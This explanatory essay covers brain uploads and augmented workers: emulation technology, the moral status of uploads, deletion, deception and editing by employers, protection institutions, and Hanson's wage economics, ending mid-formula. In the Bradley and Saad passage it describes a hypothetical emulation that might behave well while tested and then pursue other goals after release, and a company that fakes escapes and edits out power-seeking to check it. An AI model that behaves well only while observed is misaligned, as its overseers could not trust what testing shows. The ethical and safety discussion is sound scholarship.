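# Enhanced and uploaded workers: how they might be treated and what their labour would do to everyone else

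## What enhanced human labour is

Enhanced human labour is work done by uploads or augmented workers. An upload is a person whose mind runs on a computer as a working model of a scanned human brain. An augmented worker is a living human with abilities raised above the ordinary human range by drugs, implants or genetic selection. Some students and military pilots already take stimulants to stay alert, which is a weak form of augmentation. Uploads do not exist, and the most advanced attempts to build working models of brains involve worms, fish and flies.

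The main difference between augmented workers and uploads is how easily their numbers can grow. An augmented worker has one body, took about twenty years to raise and will eventually die. A better drug makes that worker more productive but doesn't create a second one. An upload is software, so once one is running, another costs only the computer it runs on.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a well-known thought experiment about uploading in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation of it. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, applied the idea to the labour market in the 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", where he considered what would happen if engineers could copy human minds before they could design artificial ones. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both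 at Oxford, published a roadmap of the scanning, modelling and computing that uploading would need.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Whole brain emulation is the technique that would produce an upload. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the basic method as scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

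Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

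A connectome shows which neurons connect but says little about how each one responds. Electron microscopy captures few of the molecules that settle this, so modellers also need recordings from living brains, ideally from the same animal. They then write equations for each neuron. A simple and common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the current arriving from other neurons, R the membrane's resistance and τ a constant that sets how fast charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, sends a pulse to its neighbours and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track its ion channels separately. Nobody yet knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs.

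To run the model, a computer updates every neuron in small time steps and exchanges signals with a body, real or virtual. For a mouse, with about 70 million neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same rate per neuron a model of one would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which a data centre can hold.

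The same authors distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs. Only an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, would be an upload. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

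### Whether a mind can run on other hardware

All of this assumes that a mind can run on something other than a brain. The usual argument for this is based on functionalism, the dominant theory in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, distraction and a wish for it to stop. If transistors can be related to one another in the same way as neurons, a system of transistors can be in pain.

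The philosopher David Chalmers has defended this conclusion with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their own experience. It is hard to say which replacement would have ended that experience, or how it could have faded without the person noticing.

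The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) makes the main opposing case in *Everything and more*. He grants that computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, is plausible, but he finds the optimism about emulation misplaced and favours a biological theory of consciousness. One reconstruction of the argument begins with "phenomenal overflow", the idea that people experience more at any moment than they can report. For example, people who glimpse a grid of letters often feel that they saw them all but can name only about four. If overflow is real, the argument goes, something besides the brain's wiring must account for experience, and a model of the wiring could lack experience. A further premise is that the attractions and aversions that get people to work depend on feeling, so an emulation without feeling might have no motives for an employer to appeal to.

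Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of the paper's three main claims are true but long known, and that the third is false. The premise about motivation looks weak. A model that reproduces every cause of a person's behaviour will also reproduce how that person seeks rewards and avoids threats, unless feeling has effects that the model leaves out, in which case the model is not yet an emulation. The doubt about experience is harder to remove. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulation of an individual brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original. Their claim is only about behaviour, so emulations might still do the work of accountants and engineers and feel nothing. Such emulations would compete with human workers, but on many views of morality nobody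 could wrong them.

### Five properties of uploads

At any instant, an upload is a set of numbers that describe the connections between its neurons, the strength of each connection and the current state of each neuron. Five properties follow from this, and most of the economics and ethics of uploads starts from them.

First, an operator can copy the numbers to another machine and run them there. Both instances remember the same childhood and training, but their lives diverge from then on. A firm with one good uploaded tax lawyer could have a thousand within hours, without waiting for anyone to grow up or go to law school, and this could change wages drastically.

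An upload can also run faster than a biological brain. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through a year in just under nine hours. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. The real gain would be far smaller, because a computer needs many operations to update one model neuron. The largest human-scale simulation so far ran 120 times slower than real time.

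An operator can pause an upload by halting the computer and keeping the file. The upload experiences no gap when it resumes. An employer could store a worker between jobs and pay only for the disk.

A saved file also serves as a backup. After an accident or a breakdown, the operator can restart the upload from its last saved state, but the upload loses whatever it has learned and experienced since. An employer could also save a worker who is rested and cheerful on a Monday morning and begin every working day from that file. An operator could also start a copy from a saved file for one task and erase it afterwards. Hanson calls such a short-lived copy a "spur".

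Editing is the least certain of the five. Anyone with access to the file can change the numbers, and a crude change, such as weakening every synapse that uses a given transmitter, might act much like a drug. To remove one memory, or to make a worker love filing, an editor would have to know how brains store memories and motives. Sandberg observes that emulation can copy intelligence without anyone understanding it, so copying could arrive well before precise editing, though copies would make it easier to learn editing by trial and error.

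### Augmented workers

Biological enhancement takes three main forms. Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders and narcolepsy, help some healthy people stay awake and concentrate, and their effects wear off within about a day. Brain implants use electrodes to record or stimulate neural activity. Patients receive them to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, for example, or to move a cursor despite paralysis, but an implant that makes a healthy worker better at a job does not yet exist. In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos created by in vitro fertilisation and estimates a trait for each from many small genetic differences, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Selection only affects who is born, so only drugs and implants can enhance existing workers. Researchers dispute the size of any gain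 from selection, which would reach the workplace about twenty years later.

### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the task into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling the two together. Recording lags behind mapping. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*, usually too slowly to detect individual pulses.

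Brain mapping has moved quickly. In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map of about 160,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, as reported in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September, with 166,700 neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with artificial intelligence helping to assemble the images, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A draft map of a larval zebrafish's brain, the first of a whole vertebrate brain, is still being proofread but may prove more useful for emulation. Researchers recorded neural activity in the same fish before slicing it, according to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, so modellers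 can compare wiring and firing cell by cell.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Basic movement in a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 140,000 | Draft of one whole brain | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | about 167,000 with nerve cord | Complete, for several individuals | Whole brain with simplified neurons |
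| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Coarse simulation with estimated wiring |

The human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly's nervous system. Recent zebrafish projects spent roughly $100 per reconstructed neuron, and at that price a map of the human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, expects costs to fall much further. He argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new microscopy, protein labels and automatic proofreading could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron, or some $120 billion for a human brain at the same rate.

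Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons. They had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The run tested whether computers could handle a simulation of this size, and could not have reproduced the researcher's mind.

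Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, made the boldest claim so far on 8 March 2026, when it released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive, Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The team had connected a published brain model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to a published model of a fly's body. Events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar, activate sensory neurons. In each cycle, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software then converts the activity of a handful of output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

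This simulated fly cannot learn or form long-term memories. It largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger, which change how a real fly responds to the same taste. Its visual system has little influence on what it does. Its legs are coordinated by controllers already trained to walk, not by the brain model, which omits the roughly 15,000 nerve-cord neurons that the controllers replace. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that three rules (groom if dusty, feed on sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same.

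*The digital sphinx*, by Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington, makes a similar point by experiment. The team got a virtual fly to walk by attaching its body to a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons and using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a separate network to translate between the two. Reviewers at the journal eLife objected that the team had not tried scrambled wiring as a control, and that the worm's own rhythmic circuits might have helped. Even so, the result shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly conceded the point in The Transmitter's article *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, saying that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

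Even people who want uploading to succeed disagree about when it might. Schons thinks the first human brain could plausibly run on a computer within a few decades. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, thinks human uploading is many decades, perhaps centuries, away. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reported that he had advised Eon against announcing an uploaded fly without very good evidence.

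### Moral status, persons and well-being

What people would owe such workers depends on three ideas from moral philosophy. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake and can therefore be wronged. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner.

Philosophers use "person" to mean a being with the full moral status that people usually ascribe to adult humans. This status gives a person protections that benefits to others do not easily override. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five, although many people accept killing a pig for a single transplant.

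Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A clerk with chronic back pain has lower well-being than a colleague without it, even if they process the same number of claims.

Andregg says that Eon wants to give its fly a rich environment in case the fly has experiences. This concern for the fly's well-being assumes that a fly can have some moral status without being a person. If a faithful upload of a human accountant had experiences, however, it would also have the memories, plans and sense of self that philosophers commonly give as grounds for counting someone as a person.

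## How an uploaded worker could be wronged

If a faithful upload had experiences, it would be a person, and its employer could wrong it in all the ways that employers wrong human staff. The employer could also do things no employer can do now, such as delete a worker at the end of the day and start an earlier version the next morning. But nobody knows how to check whether a computer has experiences, and a firm might say that it owes nothing to software until someone proves that the software has them.

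### Acting without proof

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argues that people should assume an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. He calls this the principle of assuming the most. By this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Experimenters could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers, or leave the pain system out of the model.

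In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recommends a "better safe than sorry" strategy because he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. The reasoning is that a laboratory would waste a little effort by giving painkillers to a program that feels nothing, but would torture a program that can feel by withholding them.

The argument is strongest where protection costs little. Keeping an upload running for decades could be very expensive, and if the upload felt nothing, living people would pay for it and nobody would benefit. But a firm could not treat the chance that an upload feels something as negligible. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median estimate of 90 per cent for the likelihood that computers could in principle have subjective experience, and the most common estimate was 100 per cent.

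Sandberg hopes that human emulations will help settle the matter, because researchers could ask them whether they were conscious or in pain. But their answers might be weaker evidence than they seem. An emulation that reproduces the causes of a person's speech will say it is conscious, as the original would have, whether or not it feels anything.

### Substrate and origin

Suppose that an upload does have the experiences of the accountant it came from. It still differs from her in running on silicon and in having started as a file instead of a baby. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, proposed two principles under which neither difference matters:

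- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if two beings function alike and have the same experiences, what they run on makes no difference to their moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if two beings function alike and have the same experiences, their moral status does not depend on whether they were born, built or copied.

Bostrom had stated the first principle years earlier in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), where he objected to "carbon-chauvinism" on the same grounds as racism. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue more generally in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. They add that people would probably owe more to human-grade artificial minds than to human strangers, much as parents owe more to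 their own children.

Both principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience, so they cannot show that an upload is conscious. Sandberg's principle offers a practical way to decide how to treat an upload without settling that question.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, allow two possible exceptions. One comes from Mary Ann Warren, who holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so that babies and pets have a higher status than their own capacities would give them. This does little to weaken an adult upload's claim to moral status, because Warren also holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status without any relationship.

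Shelly Kagan is the other exception. He thinks a being's status depends partly on what it could easily have been. He gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because a very similar process would have produced a typical human. This view might also raise the status of a badly damaged emulation, since a slightly better scan would have produced a healthy one.

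Equal status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a doctor may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient, who will benefit from it for longer, without thinking the older patient matters less. Similarly, an upload needs electricity and protection from hackers more than it needs sick leave.

### The first failed runs

The first human emulations may well go wrong. Sandberg warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, and that their makers would have a duty to care for them. Engineers usually delete a failed run and try again, but deleting a failed emulation might kill someone. Sandberg is not sure that the makers could store a damaged emulation while they worked on a better one. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, lists discarding imperfect emulations as one of the field's ethical issues.

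The principle of assuming the most gives poor guidance at this stage. Researchers who follow it assume that an emulation experiences as much as the original did, but a damaged emulation might have experiences that the original never had, such as constant panic.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine the development of an emulation. Their subject is alignment, the attempt to give artificial minds goals that fit human values. In 2080, a company named OpenMind combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into a single emulation, Emma. Her first settings are averages across many brains, and she has hardly any beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. It takes another million years or so of trial and error to make her coherent.

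OpenMind then puts her in virtual situations that set her interests against those of humanity. When she makes an undesirable choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her neural settings and tests her again. It induces stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It also stages betrayals and bereavements to see whether her goals survive them. This stage takes the company just under two years, during which Emma experiences about ten million years. After further tests on groups of copies, OpenMind puts her on sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

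Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They use the story to illustrate these wrongs and do not predict that a typical emulation would suffer all of them.

Emma is also an unusual case because she has no single original. A faithful upload of one accountant would start out as sane as the accountant and could skip the millions of years of confusion. The story assumes extreme speeds, since fitting ten million years into two requires a mind, or many copies together, to run five million times faster than a brain. But a much shorter period of terror would still be a serious wrong, and unfaithful early uploads could easily experience one.

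OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that, without the tests, she would never have existed. It could even give her extra pleasure to make up for the pain. Bradley and Saad offer three answers:

- Firms would rarely pay for such compensation, just as many shoppers prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that lived well.
- Compensation does not remove the wrong. Someone who once supported a colleague's pay rise may not punch her in the nose.
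- A benefit to one person cannot make up for a harm to another, so the pleasures of the finished Emma do nothing for the earlier Emmas that the company deleted.

The comparison with the colleague is imperfect, because she would have existed without the punch. A closer case is a couple who have a child only to put it to work in a mine. The child can complain of this treatment even if its life is worth living and it would not otherwise have been born. The point about the earlier Emmas is the hardest to answer, because they never reach the good part.

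OpenMind could try to prevent Emma's suffering by watching for brain states that accompany pain in humans, but neuroscientists might not recognise her pain because she spends much of her development in states that no human brain has been in. The company also has a stronger incentive to stop her from appearing to suffer than to stop her from suffering.

### Deception, surveillance and alteration at work

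Several of these methods would still be useful to an employer after testing ended. Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so OpenMind keeps returning her to earlier, more productive states.

OpenMind also deceives Emma to test whether she is safe. An emulation that knew it was being tested might behave well until its release and then pursue other goals, so the company often makes Emma believe that she has escaped into the real world. Bradley and Saad consider deception on this scale a serious wrong, especially as it is not mainly for Emma's benefit.

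A firm could start an uploaded worker from the same Monday-morning file every day without deceiving it, by telling it the date and how many days it had already worked from that file. But this news might spoil the cheerful mood that made the file valuable, which gives the firm a reason to keep quiet.

Employers can already read their staff's work email, but OpenMind can read Emma's thoughts. It usually does so without telling her, because it wants to know how she thinks when she feels unobserved. Even if she later agreed to this, her consent would mean little, because the company would have shaped it by deceiving and editing her. An ordinary employer might want the same access to find out which workers were thinking of leaving.

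A company could go further and alter a worker's mind. When Emma starts to believe that humans should not dominate artificial minds, OpenMind deletes the belief. It also weakens her ability to seek power, improve herself or change her own values. Employers have always tried to influence what workers think, but an edit removes the worker's chance to consider an argument and reject it. A company that could not yet edit precisely might try crude changes on many copies and keep the one that worked best, and the failed changes would harm the others.

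Bradley and Saad think that deception, surveillance and brainwashing are integral to alignment. This is most convincing for Emma, whose values OpenMind has to form almost from nothing. An upload of an accountant with thirty years of honest work would already have a known character, and a firm could rely on her references, as it does now. If the firm used OpenMind's methods on her anyway, it would find them harder to justify on safety grounds.

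OpenMind could also argue that if it treated Emma well, a less scrupulous rival would reach the market first and treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse helps create the race it describes, because every company can use it.

The speed at which an upload runs could harm it. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they could interact properly with the rest of society. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a client's one-second pause would last almost 17 minutes. An upload that ran much too slowly could miss most of its children's lives.

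### Erasing a copy

According to Sandberg, death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and permanently ends a person's experience and identity. Uploads could also have "partial deaths", in which an operator restores them from their last backup and they lose any memories formed since. These seem less bad, though how much less depends on the age of the backup.

Suppose an operator deletes an upload called Ruth and immediately restarts a backup made an hour earlier. If the restored upload is still Ruth, she has lost an hour of memory, as patients sometimes do under sedation, and her life continues. If she had been running at a thousand times human speed, she would have lost the memory of almost six weeks of experience.

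If the backup is ten years old, Ruth returns with no memory of the partner she met eight years ago or the child they have raised since. She still has a future, but not the one she was planning. Her partner and child have lost someone who knew them, so they have good reason to grieve.

With no backup, Ruth dies in the ordinary sense. On a common account, death is bad for someone because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad observe that, on this view, death could be much worse for an emulation than for a typical human, because the emulation might have lived indefinitely.

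A backup gives Ruth more life only if someone runs it. Another running copy can't replace a backup. If a firm runs a thousand copies of a tax lawyer for a year and then deletes one, the other 999 will remember the same childhood but not the year the deleted copy lived through.

It is also uncertain whether the restored upload would be Ruth. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one. If every running copy is a separate person, deletion kills Ruth even when the backup is only an hour old, and the operator then starts someone very like her. This view also has the awkward implication that pausing Ruth, moving her file to a better machine and wiping the first would count as killing her, although she would notice nothing.

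A more plausible view is that the loss grows with how much the copy has experienced since its last save. On this view, a copy that runs for an hour would lose little by being erased, whether or not the original's consent covers the erasure. But small losses add up, and a firm that erased ten thousand such copies a day would be destroying more than a year of experience each day.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the wrong of deleting an uploaded mind depends on whether anyone can replace it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he opposes all irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". He considers such destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. By this reasoning, deleting the last copy of an emulation would be murder. If other copies exist,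 deletion "seems at worst like property damage", because someone can restore what was lost. Aaronson suggests that living brains, unlike emulations, may be impossible to copy, since they might depend on quantum states that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying.

His rule works without settling whether emulations are conscious, which he sees as a great advantage, but it therefore leaves out the victim. Killing a hermit who has nothing to teach anyone is still murder. If an operator tortured a copy for an hour and then restored it from a backup, society would lose no valuable knowledge, but the copy, if it could feel, would have suffered terribly. The rule also treats identical victims differently. If a firm had two identical copies and deleted one after the other, the first deletion would be property damage under the rule and the second would be murder.

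Aaronson's exception for owners is also dangerous if an employer can own an upload's file. But his rule explains part of why erasure is wrong, because a backup can't restore the hour or decade since the last save, even when it can restore the rest of the person.

Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing the final state of the most advanced artificial minds so that someone could revive them later, and suggest spending about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running the minds on this storage. If a human upload needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, complete records of thousands of short-lived copies could exceed that budget. Bostrom and Shulman would accept a cheaper record of the starting file and every later input, but a computer could recalculate the final state from it only by running the copy's life again. They also hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, so recalculating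 the final state would repeat any suffering.

Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, because the makers would then have to decide when to make them and how to ensure that nobody eventually destroyed them.

Economic pressure could make erasure routine, because a firm could earn more by replacing an outdated digital worker with a better one on the same computer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a firm could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce. Huge numbers of mature minds might then last only weeks when they could have lived for centuries. If dying young is a great misfortune for someone who could have lived long, these minds would have a strong claim to more time or some other compensation.

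Replacing a worker need not mean killing her. If the new edition is Ruth with a course in current tax law, the change resembles training, but that comparison fails when the better worker is a copy of somebody else. Deletion can take something from a worker who was only ever going to run for a week, even if the alternative was not to exist. Once she is running, she can have plans for next month, and deletion prevents her from carrying them out. The owner also has gentler options, such as storing her or running her slowly on cheap hardware.

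No existing custom quite fits these cases. Schwitzgebel's 2026 essay *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* concludes that people would need new words, concepts and customs for them.

### Vulnerability and protection

Even a well-treated upload would depend on whoever controlled its computer. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, sees this dependence as a moral problem of its own. He borrows a definition from Nicholas Vrousalis, who also has a theory of exploitation. One person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if three conditions hold:

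1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

An upload needs computing power, may have only one supplier and can lose access whenever that supplier chooses. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so an upload becomes less vulnerable if it has more independent suppliers, if it needs the computing power less or if rules limit the supplier's discretion.

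An upload's dependence on others is more like a small child's than a friend's or an airline passenger's. Friends and passengers usually choose to depend on others, and most of them depend less or for a shorter time. Unlike a child, though, an upload has an adult's mind and may stay dependent for its whole existence.

Chomanski tests whether it could be right to create someone in this position by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar. The child would have a good chance of a decent life, but the genie would also implant an indestructible device that would let Balthasar change the child's personality, mood or intelligence, or kill the child, by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone always did what justice requires, but wrong if people were selfish and often enjoyed cruelty. Real people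 are somewhere in between, so Chomanski infers that creating uploads is permissible only to the extent that institutions can stop people from abusing such power.

Some philosophers would reject Chomanski's verdict on the first version. In the republican tradition, which he discusses, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's treatment depends on the master's will. On that view, Balthasar wrongs the child by holding the device, even if he never uses it. Good behaviour by employers would likewise not be enough to make an upload free.

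Chomanski then looks for institutions that would work with imperfect people. A government could license the makers of uploads, but interest groups might capture the licensing body. It could monitor them, but he cites several studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's well-being. He also finds no solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Sandberg proposed that uploads should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, perhaps with encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski replies that the officials who enforced such laws would be as fallible as the makers.

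Chomanski concludes that competing institutions are more likely to succeed in protecting uploads than a central monopoly, though he calls his solutions schematic. Under his proposal, uploads could spend part of their income on private protection agencies and switch agencies if one served them badly. Because every mistreated upload would be a potential customer, agencies would have a reason to look for abuse, perhaps by tracking the energy use of secret laboratories. Uploads could also choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

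The proposal depends on uploads having money to spend. If copying drove wages down to the cost of running a worker, as Shulman and Bostrom think possible, an upload might have nothing left for protection. Uploads who went without protection could also work for less than those who paid for it.

An upload must also be able to reach an agency. OpenMind repeatedly convinces Emma that she has escaped, and a company with that much control could also fake an agency and its lawyer, so someone outside the company would have to inspect the computer. Bostrom and Shulman argue that this is why society needs the power to monitor privately owned machines. They suggest a digital inspector that would look at everything, report any crime and then discard its memories to protect legitimate privacy. Agencies could supply such inspectors, but some authority would have to make owners admit them.

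Copying also weakens the right to leave. A human worker who resigns leaves no copy behind, but if an upload moves to another country, its employer may still have the file and can start another copy in the country it left. The upload could leave completely only if there were a trustworthy check that the employer had deleted every file, or if laws prohibited running them.

The workers most at risk are the least able to choose between agencies. A confused early emulation cannot sign a contract, and a copy that exists for an hour has little time to compare agencies. Chomanski admits that competition would probably fail for emulations of animals. He suggests that outsiders could sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. The same could work for damaged human emulations, but either kind of lawsuit needs courts with the power to enforce their judgments.

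Chomanski also judges the two kinds of institution by different standards. He counts the actual failures of public bodies against central protection, while the agencies exist only as a proposal. Their staff would be as self-interested as public officials, and an employer with a million uploads could pay an agency more to ignore mistreatment than a single upload could pay it to investigate. The child-protection studies do not show that children would be as safe without laws against abuse.

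Competition could still help uploads who earn good wages, can communicate freely and can take every copy of themselves when they leave, because they would be safer with several possible protectors than with one. For that to happen, public authorities would first have to give uploads legal rights over their files, inspect private computers and punish owners who kept secret copies.

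## How copying would set wages and who would gain

An upload can pay for protection only out of its earnings, and Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that copying would push those earnings down to the cost of running the upload. Humans doing the same work would have to accept the same pay. Total output would rise, though, so a human could end up very rich or unable to buy food, depending mainly on what they owned.

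### From one lawyer to a million

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) begins with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. She would agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earned far more than that, she would agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

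The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers what clients have to pay. She stops only when another copy would earn no more than the least she would accept. Most uploads might refuse to go that low, but this would make little difference, because the few who agreed could fill every vacancy. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the previous ones would be out of work, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of one woman.

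A profession that no upload has learned is safe only for a while. If its pay exceeds an upload's minimum by enough to cover the training, a lender can fund one copy to learn the job and then copy the graduate. Lenders also prefer uploads who will work for little, since they are the likeliest to repay. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall past what most people would tolerate and approach the physical minimum, the cost of keeping the copy running:

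w = (r + e + o) / f

Here w is the wage per hour of work, r the hourly rent of the hardware, e the hourly cost of its energy and cooling, o the hourly overheads such as repairs and security, and f the fraction of its running time the copy spends working. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson added two smaller items. One is the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, so a $1 million course split among a million copies adds $1 per copy. The other is the premium needed to get a second productive upload to compete for the job.

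Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work because they spend a larger fraction f of their running time working. A copy that works eight hours and rests sixteen has an f of one third, so its wage must cover three hours of computing for every hour worked. If the employer erases the copy after its eight hours, f is 1 and the work costs a third as much.

### When a human's pay collapses

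Suppose a human bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year and an upload can do the same amount of bookkeeping. Running the upload initially costs $200,000 a year, and this cost halves every two years.

| Years from start | Yearly cost of running the upload | Most the human can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 8 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
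| 10 | $6,250 | $6,250 |
| about 13 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

For the first four years, the upload's cost falls by three quarters but the bookkeeper's pay doesn't change. After that, her pay halves every two years. If she needs $15,000 a year for food and rent, her pay falls below that about three and a half years after the first upload matched her price.

The collapse would come sooner if uploads worked longer hours. An upload that did the work of two bookkeepers would break even two years earlier, at $100,000. But the time new workers need to learn each firm's ways could slow the collapse. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

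### Why machines might raise wages before lowering them

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, yet wages have mostly risen. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson explains this by picturing all tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. Machines replace workers whose tasks are flooded, but they make the work of those on dry land more valuable, because doing one task better raises the value of related tasks. Cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and designers. Uploads could be different because they would have roughly human abilities at nearly everything. Hanson's sea would then reach a wide plateau, where a small further fall in the cost of uploads would let them replace people at most of the tasks there at once.

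The growth model usually dated to 2001, which Hanson set out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts this into equations:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that can replace them, U, which include uploads. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much each input contributes.

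While machine workers cost too much, U is zero and the human wage is αY/H. Better computers then raise wages by raising output per person. Once machine workers are worth buying, investors add them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price. Human wages must match what a machine worker earns, so they fall as fast as computer prices do. Hanson gets this result whether the machines own themselves or belong to someone, as he pointed out on a mailing list while an early version of the paper was circulating (Hanson 1998).

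The model also gives a growth rate:

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

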